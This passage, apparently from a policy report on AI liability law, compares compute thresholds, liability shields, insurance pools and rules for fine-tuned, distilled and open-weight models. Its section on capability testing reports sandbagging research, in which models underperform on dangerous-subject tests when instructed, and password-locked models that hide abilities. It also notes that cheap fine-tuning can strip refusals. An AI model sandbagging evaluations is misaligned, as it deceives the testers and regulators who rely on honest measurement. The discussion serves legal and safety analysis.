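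Ball says that his scheme would probably not cover catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic, on its own. For those he suggests either collective insurance like the nuclear industry's or a shield for developers who meet technical standards set by a regulator or standards body. SB 3444 would do almost the reverse. It would leave ordinary accidents to tort law, shield developers only from liability for catastrophes, and let each developer write its own standard.

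### Lost compensation and weaker incentives

The most obvious objection is that the families of 120 people could not recover $1.2 billion from a careless developer able to pay it. They could still sue the terrorist, but the terrorist is unlikely to have that much money.

The shield also makes some precautions unprofitable. Suppose outside tests of system A cost $2 million and would cut the chance of the 120-death disaster by one percentage point, reducing the expected loss by $12 million. A firm that expects to pay for its negligence will run the tests. Under SB 3444, its expected liability for that disaster is zero with or without them, unless skipping them would be reckless. The firm would still care about its reputation and smaller accidents, but it would lose its main financial reason to run the tests.

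Supporters of a shield could cite Ball's reading of the evidence, which is that liability only weakly motivates companies to prevent extreme disasters because managers tend to put such risks out of mind. If he is right, a shield would reduce deterrence only slightly. But the case for a shield would also be weaker, because liability that managers ignore can't be holding back innovation much.

Law professors who commented on the bill mostly objected that it would require too little of developers in exchange for immunity. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that intent or recklessness is not commonly the standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, which are typically liable regardless of fault. Gabriel Weil called publication "a very weak requirement" for near total protection.

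### Why a compute threshold fits a shield badly

Anyone who accepts all the arguments for a shield still has to explain why it should depend on compute. If models trained with more compute are more dangerous, the threshold gives immunity to the developers whose models are most likely to cause a catastrophe. If they aren't, there is no reason to treat the makers of A and C differently.

A supporter could answer that the shield is a trade of liability protection for published safety plans, and that the public learns more from the largest developers' plans than from a university department's. That is probably true, but it only explains why a law might ask large developers for plans. If the trade is a good one, it is odd to exclude C's maker, whose plan then stays private and whose liability stays in place. PPC Land correctly adds that a higher threshold narrows the shield, which limits the damage,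 but only by protecting fewer, larger developers.

The threshold would also give developers a reason to use more compute. Under the ARCH Act, a firm could avoid $12 million of expected liability by trimming its run from 1.01 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25. Under SB 3444, a firm whose carelessness created the same risk could avoid the same liability by extending its run from the lower figure to the higher. The extra 2 × 10^24 operations would cost

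0.02 × $70 million = $1.4 million

at the 2024 estimate. The extra operations don't have to improve the model. The firm could repeat some of the data and still cross the line, and no safety rule would improve as a result.

Proof of compute would be less of a problem for claimants under a liability shield than under the ARCH Act. A defendant who relies on an immunity ordinarily has to show that it qualifies, so the developer, which holds the records, would have to prove its own compute figure.

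### Shields without a compute test

Other American proposals have offered developers protection regardless of model size. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). It would protect a developer from claims over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

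To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that steer the product's behaviour. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material failure. If it missed that deadline and the delay caused an injury, it would lose the immunity.

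These conditions are considerably stricter than SB 3444's, and the injured person usually has somebody else to sue. If a doctor accepts a fatal dose that any careful doctor would have questioned, the family can claim against the doctor. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that the professional remains responsible for the advice and that her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity". But if no careful doctor could have caught the error, the doctor isn't negligent, and the developer is immune even if it was negligent, so the family gets nothing. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker entry, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

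California's SB 813 originally made the shield depend on a private certificate. In the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated independent bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer could have defended against any claim for personal injury or property damage by showing that its product was certified when the injury happened. The office of the bill's author, Senator McNerney, presented this as legal protection in return for meeting voluntary standards. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation welcomed a process that would reward early cooperation instead of relying on litigation.

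A certificate from an outside body is better evidence of care than a plan the developer wrote for itself. But SB 813's defence for certified developers would have protected even reckless ones, because it would have failed only against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity discourages careful planning and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the certifying bodies would audit their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one. The attorney general could have removed a certifying body after a product it had certified did significant harm, but the people already injured would still have faced the defence.

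By May 2025 the certificate created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This protects developers much less, because a claimant in a negligence case must already prove carelessness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a later version that would set up a commission to write standards for AI auditors, and lists no certification defence. The bill became law in 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

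| Shield | What switches it on | Harm covered | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Compute above 10^26 or $100 million, plus a published plan and report | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, in the two listed ways | Intent or recklessness |
| RISE Act | Published model card and specification, and use by a licensed professional | Errors in professional services, of any size | Recklessness or wilful misconduct |
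| SB 813, March 2025 | A private body's certificate | Any personal injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | A private body's certificate | Harms caused by certified AI | Proof of carelessness |

### What the nuclear industry pays for its cap

The nuclear industry has the best-known American limit on liability for disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and must also pay into a common fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. Their liability ends when both layers, which now total well over $10 billion, are exhausted, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining costs. PPC Land reports that the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It also contrasts the strict liability in nuclear law with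 the Illinois bill's requirement of recklessness.

A nuclear operator pays for damage from the first dollar up to a very high limit, while a developer under SB 3444 would pay nothing if it had merely been careless.

An AI version might look like this. Ten developers each carry $500 million of insurance, and each promises up to another $100 million after a disaster that any of them causes. The money available for one disaster is

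$500 million + 10 × $100 million = $1.5 billion

which would cover the 120 deaths in full. Each developer would also have a reason to worry about the others' safety, since it would share their bills. A compute threshold could identify who must join, as it could for compulsory insurance under the ARCH Act, and a mistake in it would cost a harmless developer only a premium. The fund would still be far too small for the worst cases, since it would cover 0.015% of the $10 trillion loss from a million deaths.

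Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be "a decent step", partly because insurers would then have to work out the actual risks. Weil is wary of copying the nuclear model further, because scientists broadly know which regulations prevent reactor accidents but nobody yet knows this for AI. He thinks that if the government covered the largest AI losses without comparable safety rules, it would be giving up on reducing the risks. This is a good objection to government coverage, but a much weaker one to compulsory insurance with a high limit, because developers would still pay for most of the accidents they are likely to cause.

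## Who is responsible after fine-tuning, distillation or open release

A compute threshold, whether it imposes duties, raises liability or bars claims, usually applies to training done by one firm. But other people usually then modify the model by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model by averaging their parameters, or distilling it into a smaller one. If the developer has published the parameters (an "open-weight" release), anybody can do this without asking. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reported more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in December 2024.

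Suppose the developer of system A publishes the system's parameters, a small firm fine-tunes them, and the modified model helps somebody kill 120 people. Most rules for modified models compare the compute used for the modification with a fixed number or with the compute used in the original training run. Under Tsalidis's two model bills, responsibility depends instead on what each party contributed to the harm.

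### A third of the original compute

The European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For system A, that is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $47 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

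The Commission chose a fraction because processing the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. By the usual formula, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change N, so a third of the original compute corresponds to a third of the original tokens. System A was trained on about 70 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 24 trillion more to reach a third.

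If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For system A, this is a twentieth of the ordinary threshold, and that much compute costs about $2.3 million. Modifiers of system A therefore face a lower threshold if its developer keeps the training compute secret, though a rough outside estimate may be enough to restore the higher one.

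The European Commission's draft was far stricter. Its threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, so anyone who spent about $2,100 on fine-tuning would have become a provider. Under the final version, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

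A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold normally has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test never applies to the original developer, because that developer's later training is part of the same model's lifecycle.

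The test also applies to each modifier separately. If three firms fine-tuned system A in turn, each using 30% of its original compute, they would nearly double the total compute, but none of them would become a provider under this criterion.

### Merged and distilled models in the European count

Merging models takes almost no compute, so the Commission counts the compute used to train the original models. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a merged model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. It is less clear whether the person who merged them becomes the provider, since that person used so little compute.

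For a distilled model, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It counts the compute the teacher uses to generate training data for the student, including data the student's developer discards, unless the data are publicly accessible.

This makes a surprising difference to system B. Suppose system A wrote all of the roughly five trillion tokens that B learned from. A has about 470 billion parameters and needs two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the writing took

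2 × (4.7 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding B's own 10^24 gives 5.7 × 10^24, still below 10^25. If the startup had discarded half of A's output, and so had to generate twice as many tokens, the total would have been 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. In practice, student models are usually trained partly on ordinary text, which would lower the total. A startup could perhaps also lower it by publishing the tokens.

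System B's startup is itself a provider even if B's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, because that compute exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Below 10^25 FLOP, the heavier duties for systemic risk apply to the startup only if the Commission designates the model.

### Fixed figures and the 15% proposal

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $21 million, so the compute test was harder to meet. If chips kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost test would have become the harder one a little more than two years later.

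Pistillo and Villalobos found a gap in the bill, whose fine-tuning clause applied only if the starting model was already covered. On their reading, a firm could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it with another 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26, and the bill would not cover the result.

They proposed their own rule for the 2023 US executive order, which was still in force when they wrote and did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold. Regulators would ignore fine-tuning compute until it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, either in one go or in total, and would then add it to the count.

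The figure comes from an attempt to find the smallest addition that makes a model measurably better. Pistillo and Villalobos used data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, in which a model's loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They put the random variation in the loss at about 1%. To be 95% sure that an improvement was real, they required the loss to fall by 2%, which takes

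0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15%.

This shows when an improvement can be distinguished from noise, not when a model becomes more dangerous. It also relies on a relationship from pre-training, where the extra data are more of the same, whereas developers choose fine-tuning data for a purpose. The paper's evidence points to much lower figures. In three families of models it charts, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute and had a significant effect on test scores, particularly in narrow tasks. The paper also cites a method that greatly improved results with 0.1% to 1%.

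The 15% cut-off also has odd effects on fine-tuning just above or below it. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning it with 1.4 × 10^25 counts and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26. Fine-tuning it with 1.3 × 10^25 falls below 15% and doesn't count, although the real total is 1.03 × 10^26. The paper also claims that, under its rule, the American threshold would cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That can't be right if the fine-tuning is anywhere near 15%, since the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25.

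Their practical argument is better. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute, so a regulator that counted all fine-tuning would have tens of thousands of modifiers to watch. They estimated that 15% of the compute for a training run at the American threshold would cost more than $15 million, which only large organisations can afford.

### Distillation and New York's clause

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a student should come under the rules whenever its teacher is above the threshold. This would cover system B. It would also stop a developer from avoiding the rules by training a large model, never releasing it, and selling only a small student. But a great deal of text on the web now comes from chatbots, so a legislature would have to decide how much of it a model can be trained on before it counts as a student.

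They also suggest lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe, because they estimate that distillation can cut compute by up to that factor. System B would fall well below the American threshold and miss the European one by a single operation, unless regulators also counted the compute used to generate A's tokens for it. The savings vary too much for one divisor to work well. In the examples they cite, the best distilled models in one study matched others with 60% less compute, while another model used one-fiftieth of its teacher's compute.

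They propose similar discounts for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and for heavy use of inference. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the usual inference compute is about as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. That would bring system B into scope, but a deployer may choose how much inference compute the model uses, so the startup could owe duties because of a customer's setting.

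New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, which buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 2024 prices. System B, which cost about $700,000, would not have qualified, but a student model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have. The text that replaced this version in 2026 uses California's test of more than 10^26 operations, which System B does not meet.

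The table shows how much system A can be fine-tuned before each rule applies, the cost at 2024 prices, and what happens to B.

| Rule | Line for fine-tuning system A | Cost | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | 6.7 × 10^25 | $47 million | Ordinary duties only |
| European guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million | Ordinary duties only |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | $21 million | Outside |
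| Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | $21 million | Outside |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, teacher above the line | None | None | Covered |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | None for fine-tuning | None | Outside, too cheap |

### A change that costs twenty dollars

Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a modifier undoes this in system A by training it on 10,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That takes

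6 × (4.7 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

which is about one seven-millionth of A's original compute and costs about $20. None of the fine-tuning lines in the table comes close to catching it, yet for a terrorist looking for help with a toxin it may matter more than another $47 million of training.

The European guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, which removing safeguards could well cause. But the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional cases as those above one-third of the original model's training compute, so a modifier that used less could reasonably think it had no provider obligations.

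A regulator could measure the change in the model's behaviour instead. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's abilities or individual answers before and after modification, with compute and data as substitute measures. If A used to refuse 98 of 100 dangerous requests and now refuses three, the comparison would show the change. Testing 80,000 modified models this way would be expensive, but after an accident a court needs a test of only the model involved.

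A person who strips a model's safeguards should be responsible for doing so, however little it cost. It is harder to say whether that responsibility should replace the developer's, since a developer that publishes its model's parameters knows that somebody will try to remove the safeguards. A compute rule for modifiers is poorly suited to this question because it is designed to identify who has become the provider of the new model and doesn't weigh the parties' relative fault.

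### "Substantial alteration"

Tsalidis's product liability bill makes the developer of a frontier model its manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered it. To show substantial alteration, the developer must prove that the change materially affected the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that it was the proximate cause of the harm (the cause that the law treats as close enough to carry liability). Whoever altered the model then becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

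The bill excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". So if A's parameters are public and someone spends $20 to remove its refusals, A's developer remains the manufacturer. The developer would have a better chance of avoiding that status if a modifier had trained A on a private collection of pathogen experiments, giving it an ability it never had. Even then, the claimant could reply that biologists routinely fine-tune open models.

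A developer that remains the manufacturer is not automatically liable, because the claimant still has to show a defect. But in deciding whether the model was defective, a court must consider how well its safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer tested for this if it released the parameters or might do so. An open-weight developer that tested the model only with its safeguards intact would struggle to argue that it was not defective.

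The bill also covers those who modify a model. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each counts as a manufacturer, including the developer of the base model. Anyone in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, including a firm that fine-tunes a model for resale, is jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Whoever pays can then recover a share from the others.

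If 120 deaths lead to a judgment of $1.2 billion and the court puts 60% of the responsibility on a modifier worth $5 million, the families can collect the full amount from A's developer. The developer can claim $720 million from the modifier but will get at most $5 million. This protects the families but leaves the developer paying at least $715 million of the modifier's share.

### The ARCH Act's chain of developers

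The ARCH Act, also by Tsalidis, applies the same idea to strict liability. Its "chain of development" includes the developer of the base model, anyone who materially improved it, and anyone who released the parameters. It expressly covers models derived by distillation, but excludes contributors too remote from the harm for a reasonable jury to find them a proximate cause.

However, the chain includes only frontier AI developers, and the startup that built system B is not one. If B kills 120 people, the startup owes nothing under the Act, while A's developer could be strictly liable for all 120 deaths because it made the model from which B derives. The startup chose to build B and decided how to test it, but the victims' families could hold it liable only by proving negligence or a defect.

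This is defensible if A's developer sold the startup the outputs for that purpose, but much less so if the startup collected them secretly, against the developer's terms. The developer would then argue that its contribution was too remote, and the Act doesn't settle how a court should rule on that argument.

A separate clause of the Act makes a developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of that model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release. If the developer of A publishes A's parameters on 1 March 2027, the clause covers a disaster caused by someone's fine-tuned copy in February 2032 but not one in April 2032.

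The drafting needs work because the general rule on chains also covers firms that released parameters, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. A claimant in April 2032 would rely on that rule, while the developer would argue that the five-year clause was meant to be the only rule for open weights. If the developer is right, open-weight developers can also defend themselves by showing that the harm was unforeseeable, which developers of closed models cannot do.

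Five years is at least a sensible length. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a rival could match a 10^26 FLOP model after five years with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for under $300,000 at 2024 prices. By then the old release would add very little to what a criminal could get elsewhere.

### Should the original developer answer for open weights?

The main argument against holding developers liable after open release is that they no longer control the model. Once the parameters are public, a developer can't watch for misuse, cut off a customer or correct a fault for everyone at once, as it could with a closed model. It also can't withdraw the copies, and it may never learn who has them.

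The developer chooses whether to release a model's parameters, and that is the last point at which anyone can prevent every later misuse, so the law has good reason to demand more care before release. The European Commission moves duties to heavy modifiers because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. By the same reasoning, the developer remains responsible when the removal of safeguards is cheap and predictable.

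Open release also benefits people other than the developer, since researchers can inspect the model and small firms can build on it without paying. The EU's AI Act therefore exempts providers of free open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The new Product Liability Directive goes further and excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity.

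Strict liability could remove some of the benefits of open release. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $1.2 billion disaster within five years. A firm that sells access can cover the expected $1.2 million by raising its prices. A firm that gives the model away can't, and might keep it closed. The expected liability would be a minor deterrent for a large company that releases models for strategic reasons, but a serious one for a non-profit. The ARCH Act exempts accredited universities but not other non-profit developers.

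If the original developer is not liable, victims or modifiers bear the cost, and most modifiers have little money and cannot test a model for rare dangers. Strict liability for every modifier would discourage useful work without compensating many people. The ARCH Act avoids this by leaving those outside the chain to ordinary law. That seems right for a firm that trains a model to summarise Danish court judgments, but not for one that advertises a version without safeguards, and courts can distinguish the two under negligence law.

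It would be better to divide responsibility according to where the dangerous ability came from. If a modified model designed a toxin, experts could switch off the original model's refusals and test whether it could have done the same. If so, the original developer released that ability and should have to justify the decision; otherwise, the ability came from the modifier. This test is easier with open weights than with a closed model, because the claimant's experts can download the original without a court order.

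Comparing the original and modified models will not always give a clear result. A modifier may add a little to an ability the original nearly had, and a court would then have to divide the damages. Responsibility can also shift without any further training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a system designed for harmless uses can move into a stricter class when an operator repurposes it. If a hospital lets a general chatbot set insulin doses and a patient dies, comparing the hospital's model with the original would show no difference.

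## Triggers based on capability, use, developer size or conduct

A threshold based on compute, data or architecture treats a general chatbot the same whether or not a hospital uses it to set insulin doses, because the hospital does no training. Legislators could instead base liability on what a model can do, what people use it for, how big its developer is, or how carefully everyone involved behaved. Congress spent much of 2026 discussing bills that use one or more of these triggers.

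### Testing for dangerous abilities

Compute is a proxy for capability, so one alternative is to measure capability directly. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. To test hacking, testers give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and count how often it breaks in. In biology, they may ask one group of novices to plan a difficult laboratory task with the model's help and another to plan it with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift".

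Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the American non-profit METR, have generally needed a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

A capability trigger handles the two cases that compute thresholds handle worst. If system B learned to hack from system A, a hacking test could reveal that skill, even though B took only 10^24 FLOP to train. A toxin-design test could do the same for system C. A capability threshold also doesn't become outdated as training becomes more efficient, because breaking into a hospital's network does the same damage however little compute the model needed to learn how.

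The weakness is that a good score proves an ability, but a poor score doesn't prove its absence. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in every 100 attempts. The chance that it fails all 100 attempts in a test is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so the test has more than a one-in-three chance of missing the ability altogether. A criminal who let the same model try 500 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

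Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. Better instructions, extra tools or some cheap fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a test missed, and criminals have months to find them after release. A model may even do badly on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) found that two leading models of the time could, when instructed, underperform on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their usual scores on harmless ones. The experiment doesn't show that they would hide an ability without being told to.

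Greenblatt and colleagues reported a more reassuring result the same year. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring it back. Outside testers can use this method only if the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

Liability adds another problem, because the developer controls the measurement. Suppose a state made developers strictly liable for any model that solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer that spent a month on elicitation might get 40%, and one that ran the tests in an afternoon might get 15% from the same model. The developer that tested badly would avoid strict liability. Under a compute threshold, a developer would have to falsify records to get a lower figure for the same training run. A legislature could reduce the problem by using independent testers,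 or by presuming that a model has the ability if nobody has tested it properly.

At trial, test results are useful mainly as evidence of what the developer knew before release, and a court can consider them for that purpose without a threshold.

### Listing the dangerous uses

A model that is unlikely to hurt anyone while writing birthday poems could kill a patient while setting insulin doses. A hospital that uses the model to set doses also knows more about its patients than the developer does, so there is a good case for a rule that depends on use and applies to whoever chose that use.

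In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose such a law and supplied a draft. An annex would have listed the high-risk AI systems and the critical sectors that used them. Anyone who operated a listed system would have been strictly liable for the harm it caused, and the operator in day-to-day control would have had to carry insurance. Operators could not have defended themselves by showing they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Operators of unlisted systems would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault.

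The Parliament's draft capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million for each operation of a system, however many people were hurt. The family of one dead patient could have received up to €2 million, but 120 families would have had to share that sum, about €16,700 each. The rule would therefore have worked fairly well for ordinary accidents but very badly for disasters. The ARCH Act has the opposite fault because it does nothing for the family of a single victim.

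The Commission did not take up the idea. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, kept fault as the basis of liability and left strict liability to a review five years later. Use still mattered, because the directive relied on the AI Act's high-risk category, which includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Someone harmed by a high-risk system could have asked a court to order its provider or user to disclose evidence, and the court would have presumed a breach of duty if they refused to comply. Courts would also have presumed causation more readily for high-risk systems than for others, where the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

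In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement. The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap, but it covers only defective products and certain kinds of damage, so it does not help someone whose loan application was rejected by a biased system.

Triggers based on lists of uses suit general-purpose models badly. Developers can't know everything that customers will do with a model, and strict liability for operators achieves very little when the operator is a terrorist using the model to design a toxin. Lists can also go out of date. A legislator writing one in 2020 would probably have thought of self-driving cars before chatbots that teenagers confide in.

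Some American bills cover chatbots specifically. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and minors, would apply to anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to people in the United States, according to the text on the website Bill Sponsor. It excludes programs that can only discuss a narrow subject, but it has no size test, so a one-person company with a small model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

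### Regulating the firm

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers should regulate the firm instead of the model. Safety rules for frontier AI would apply to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

The argument for triggers based on the developer is that much of the risk comes from what a company does around its models. It may secure their parameters poorly, or use an unreleased model carelessly in its own research. A rule that applies to the company can cover all of this, and it doesn't need rewriting when developers move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. It would also cover a small model that the company distilled from a larger one. A trigger based on spending could be checked against the company's accounts, though accountants might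 disagree about what counts as AI research.

Legislators have so far kept compute thresholds and added tests of developer size. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, defined large developers the same way, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

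The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

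Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

These tests give quite different results for three invented firms, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

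| Developer | State laws, heavier duties | FRONTIER Act, "large" or above | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells nothing and spends $2 billion a year on AI research | No | No | Yes |
| Earns $100 million a year from AI and spends $500 million | No | Yes | No |
| Earns $5 billion a year from AI and spends $4 billion | Yes | Yes, as "very large" | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act has a gap. The laboratory that sells nothing may have the most dangerous model of the three, yet it avoids the heavier duties because it has no customers. Anthropic's use of "or" is better drafting here, though it would need a lower spending figure to cover the middle firm.

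All frontier developers would have to report safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. Large ones would also have to publish and follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year, and very large ones would have to accept continuing assessment by a licensed verification body. The plan would have to include the developer's own thresholds for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability. Which developers are covered would therefore depend on compute, while what they do about each model would depend on its capabilities.

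An official in the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in training efficiency, even though these are the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and each later order up to 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. System B could not be suspended this way because it isn't a frontier model. Most violations of the bill would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that hid an incident for a month might owe as much as $30 million. These penalties are much higher than those under the state laws, but victims would still need to sue under ordinary law, which the bill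 leaves in place.

Anthropic sent lawmakers its own draft bill in October. It has not made the draft public, but Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes the company as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

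Developer size is a sensible basis for requiring audits, which small firms can't afford, and insurance, because size indicates how much a firm can pay. It is a poor basis for deciding which victims can claim compensation. A cyclist's injuries are just as serious when a startup's software caused the crash, and low revenue doesn't make a startup less careless. If strict liability applied only to large developers, the startup behind system B would have an advantage over a larger competitor selling an equally dangerous model.

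### Judging the people who build AI

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, objects to all rules that focus on the technology, including the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, strict liability and product liability. He thinks these rules let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Under negligence, a court instead examines how people designed, tested and maintained the system.

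The standard is what a reasonably prudent AI modeller would have done, and it applies equally to unpaid hobbyists and paid experts. A developer can't plead ignorance of a common technique, but it doesn't have to adopt research that isn't yet established. The makers of systems A and B would therefore face the same basic question in court, whatever their compute or revenue.

Choi also responds to the argument that strict liability forces developers to use knowledge that courts can't see, such as the unusual research that A's engineers knew about. Choi argues that if nobody knows how to reduce the risk at a reasonable cost, strict liability is only a penalty. This is partly right, but a developer that can't make a model safe can still delay its release, and a penalty gives it a reason to do so.

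The main difficulty with negligence is deciding what counts as reasonable. Choi admits that attempts to define reasonable software development have long failed. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because relatively few people build the leading models and they use similar methods. He suggests that courts could treat developers like doctors, who satisfy the law if they follow an established school of practice, even a minority one. That would give developers more certainty, but it would make it harder to hold a whole industry responsible for a bad practice, as courts could under ordinary negligence in the case of the tugboats without radios.

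Negligence law also leaves some losses uncompensated. A claimant needs an actual injury, so a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model owes no damages if no harm follows. Many courts reject claims for purely financial loss, such as lost profits.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Durbin and Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, mixes conduct with product liability. It covers nearly any software that makes or assists decisions, with no compute, size or minimum-harm test. A developer is liable if the claimant proves that one of the following caused the harm:

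- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- the system's failure to live up to an express promise about it
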